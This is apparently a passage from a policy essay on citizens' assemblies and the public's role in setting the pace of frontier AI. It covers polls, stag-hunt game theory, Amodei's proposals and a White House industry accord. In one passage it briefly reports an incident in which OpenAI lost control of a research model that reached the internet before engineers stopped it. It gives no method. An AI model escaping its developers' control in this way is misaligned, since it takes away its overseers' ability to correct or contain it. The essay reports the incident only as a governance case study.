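Americans also tend to favour slower AI development, but the share who do depends heavily on the question asked. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each with 1,005 to 2,140 respondents.

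| Pollster and dates in 2026 | What it asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Whether Americans' "use of artificial intelligence" is growing too fast, too slowly or about as it should | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% | 41% |
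| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

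In polls about a week apart, CBS and Quinnipiac asked adults what companies should do, and their results differed by 22 percentage points. The wording probably contributed, though other differences between the polls may account for some of the gap. Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing down and a condition for speeding up again. CBS gave neither, and 37% of its respondents preferred the current pace, compared with 14% of Quinnipiac's. Some people may support a hold that lasts until somebody has checked the models but oppose a slowdown with no stated purpose or end.

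Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. This result is harder to interpret, because somebody who objects to a data centre's noise or electricity use could agree without having any view on frontier models.

None of the five questions mentioned China, lost medical benefits, or how much slower development should be, so respondents had no reason to consider what a slowdown would give up. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls only broadly indicate how the public may judge different proposals. These polls are good evidence that most Americans would not object to a slower pace in principle, but a government can't use them to decide how much to slow development. They do give it reason to ask the public more carefully.

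### What to ask an assembly, and what to leave to others

A citizens' assembly could consider those missing trade-offs if it is asked the right kind of question. Assemblies are very well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. The French climate convention did comparable work when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals and considered who should carry the burden.

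An assembly can decide beforehand what officials may and may not do in an emergency. Afterwards, it can judge whether they kept to those limits and whether their reasons were good enough. It is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, such as why a model reached the internet, because that has to be done within minutes or hours and takes specialised knowledge and access to details that might help an attacker. It is nearly as unsuited to choosing the emergency response, because it can't meet fast enough.

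OpenAI's loss of control over a research model in September 2026 shows how this division would work. Before the incident, an assembly could have set the company's duties, such as whose agreement it needed before restarting training. Engineers would still have stopped the model and found the fault, as they did. Months later, an assembly could have used a factual account from independent investigators to examine whether the company had met those duties.

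The people who review an emergency should not be the ones who wrote the rules for it, since they may be reluctant to conclude that their own rules were bad. Choosing new reviewers by lottery would easily solve this. Value judgments and diagnosis also overlap more than the division between them suggests. To decide whether staff were right to let a model run for another half hour, an assembly needs to know what the alerts showed at the time, and the investigators who summarise that evidence will influence the verdict.

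### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious plan for involving the public concerns the pace of development, the hardest of the four decisions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start from the fact that people who want to slow down are not doing so. In September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang attribute the lack of action to two nested races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation,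 so ending that race would also remove the best excuse for continuing the one between companies.

Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

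Companies in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to force them. Suppose the companies are in a stag hunt, where a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so too. With five rivals, each 90% likely to slow down independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the company will race even though it trusts each rival fairly well. If inspections raise the 90% to 95%, the chance that all five slow down rises to 77%, and the company should slow down too.

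Landemore and Tang say that this reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI begin to provide verification. But the companies bring in those evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An independent assembly might be a more credible witness, but it would depend on technical inspectors for every fact about what the companies are doing.

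Whether a race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the racers think it is. Suppose winning is worth 15 if AI turns out well and nothing if it ends in disaster, while a shared slowdown is worth 10. A government will then prefer racing to a shared slowdown if it puts the chance of disaster below one in three. A government that puts the chance at 60% values racing at 6, as in the example above, and will slow down if it trusts the others. A government that puts it at 20% values racing at 12, so it will race even if it is certain that everyone else would hold back.

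President Trump's position resembles that of the second government, which races because it expects to win something worth having. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." No witness can reassure a government with that motive. Landemore and Tang's argument may fit the companies better, since their leaders say publicly that they fear the result of the race. Governments probably need evidence about the danger before they need assurance about rivals.

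### While rivals continue

The American administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would gain. According to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. But he also said after the talks that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", as Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and an earlier summit led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He gave no details of the guardrails, and his administration has not accepted a limit on the speed of American development.

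The objection that a country would lose its lead applies more to a slowdown than to a discussion about one. Developers can keep training models while an assembly meets, and deciding how much risk to accept or who may order a shutdown doesn't slow them down. An assembly could also recommend a limit on the speed of AI development that would take effect only once China accepted the same limit and inspectors could check it. If China refused, the United States would have lost only the cost of the meetings. But a conditional offer would do little to reduce the danger in the meantime, and each side might wait for the other to accept first.

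David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, thinks a worried company should slow down on its own. In a post quoted in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026), he told AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks argues that a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous compensation claims, and that customers already punish unreliable models. He also doubts METR's independence, because he considers it entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff.

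Sacks is right that a company can act alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training, and that liability encourages care. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Courts also award compensation after the damage is done, which helps little in a catastrophe. And if each company decides for itself, the public has no part in the decision until someone sues.

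### Too late or too early

If Amodei's estimate of 6–12 months is right, a slow assembly could easily report after the event it was meant to prevent. A faster format or a panel recruited in advance would reduce that risk. Organizers could also reduce it by asking first for the one or two most important decisions, such as a red line on AI that improves itself without human control, and leaving the rest for later meetings.

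A global assembly could also meet too soon. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s. Members might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change was a problem for the distant future, and governments could then have cited that conclusion for years as humanity's considered view. The discussion also predicts that members in most countries would not bring up AI safety by default, and raises the concern that the first global deliberation on AI might be the last.

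There is good reason to give every verdict an expiry date. An assembly on risk tolerance could meet again after a year, or sooner if evaluators report an AI capability that members had assumed was far off. But the organisers would have to secure funding and a commitment to a second meeting at the start, because governments that like the first verdict will have little reason to pay for another. Organisers can also put catastrophic risk on the agenda themselves, though members should remain free to decide that other problems matter more.

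### Whose assembly, and who would listen?

Neither leading AI power would have much reason to obey an assembly chosen by global lottery. If 1,000 members mirrored the world's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. Congress seems unlikely to limit American companies because of a vote in which Americans had 4% of the seats. Recruiters would also need the Chinese government's permission to work freely in China, and members there might not feel able to disagree with the government in public. Both problems weaken the claim that all sides would trust the assembly as a witness.

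Landemore accepts that early versions of a global process would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. She would like the United Nations to convene the final assembly. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips and computing power. These penalties could influence a country that depends on others for chips. They would matter much less to the United States, whose restraint the plan most needs, because its companies design the best chips and train the leading models.

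National assemblies avoid part of this difficulty because a parliament can turn their advice into law. Several countries can also hold assemblies on the same question at once. If assemblies in the United States, China and Europe separately drew similar red lines, their governments would have a starting point for negotiation, and nobody would have to accept the authority of a foreign vote.

Companies may ignore even a representative result. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. According to Landemore, the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Yet a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI chose ten teams from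 nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

AI companies have shown that they can use public input, but they mostly haven't done so. A promise to respond to it would help a little. A legislature could help more by making a citizens' assembly's risk limit the default, to apply from a fixed date unless elected members voted to change it. Companies that wanted a different limit would then have to persuade the legislature in public, rather than ignore the assembly's report. Such a rule gives considerable power to unelected people, so the legislature should keep the final vote.

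### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Neither of the two most prominent American plans in the autumn of 2026 included such a default. Amodei set out three steps in September. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

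Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous model would behave. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. However, none of the three steps gives the public a part in setting the pace, and companies, evaluators and governments would decide how to use the extra time.

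Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moves closer to public control by outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves without effective limits), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Elected legislators would have to pass such a law, and they could hold hearings or commission an assembly before setting the speed limit. But the essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. A fair deliberation would have to let members consider that option, even if they rejected it after hearing Amodei's reasons.

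Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the leader's position, so outsiders have a reason to examine the details. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, though, and a law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

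The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

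The accord has deadlines, which Amodei's September steps lack. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines may produce better checks sooner than a law Congress has yet to debate. But directors, employees and hired auditors will carry out the checks, and none of them has to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The public's influence on the board will depend on who chooses the members and whether they publish their reasons.

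Secrecy has already limited what people can contribute. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. On September 9, policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should develop the framework openly. Officials may have good reason to withhold particular tests, but people can't comment on review rules they aren't allowed to read.

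Lack of time was a weaker excuse for leaving the public out of the accord, which was signed 124 days before the minimum standards were due. The European Commission's latest citizens' panel took 80 days, including recruitment, so a similar American panel could have advised on the standards with about six weeks to spare.
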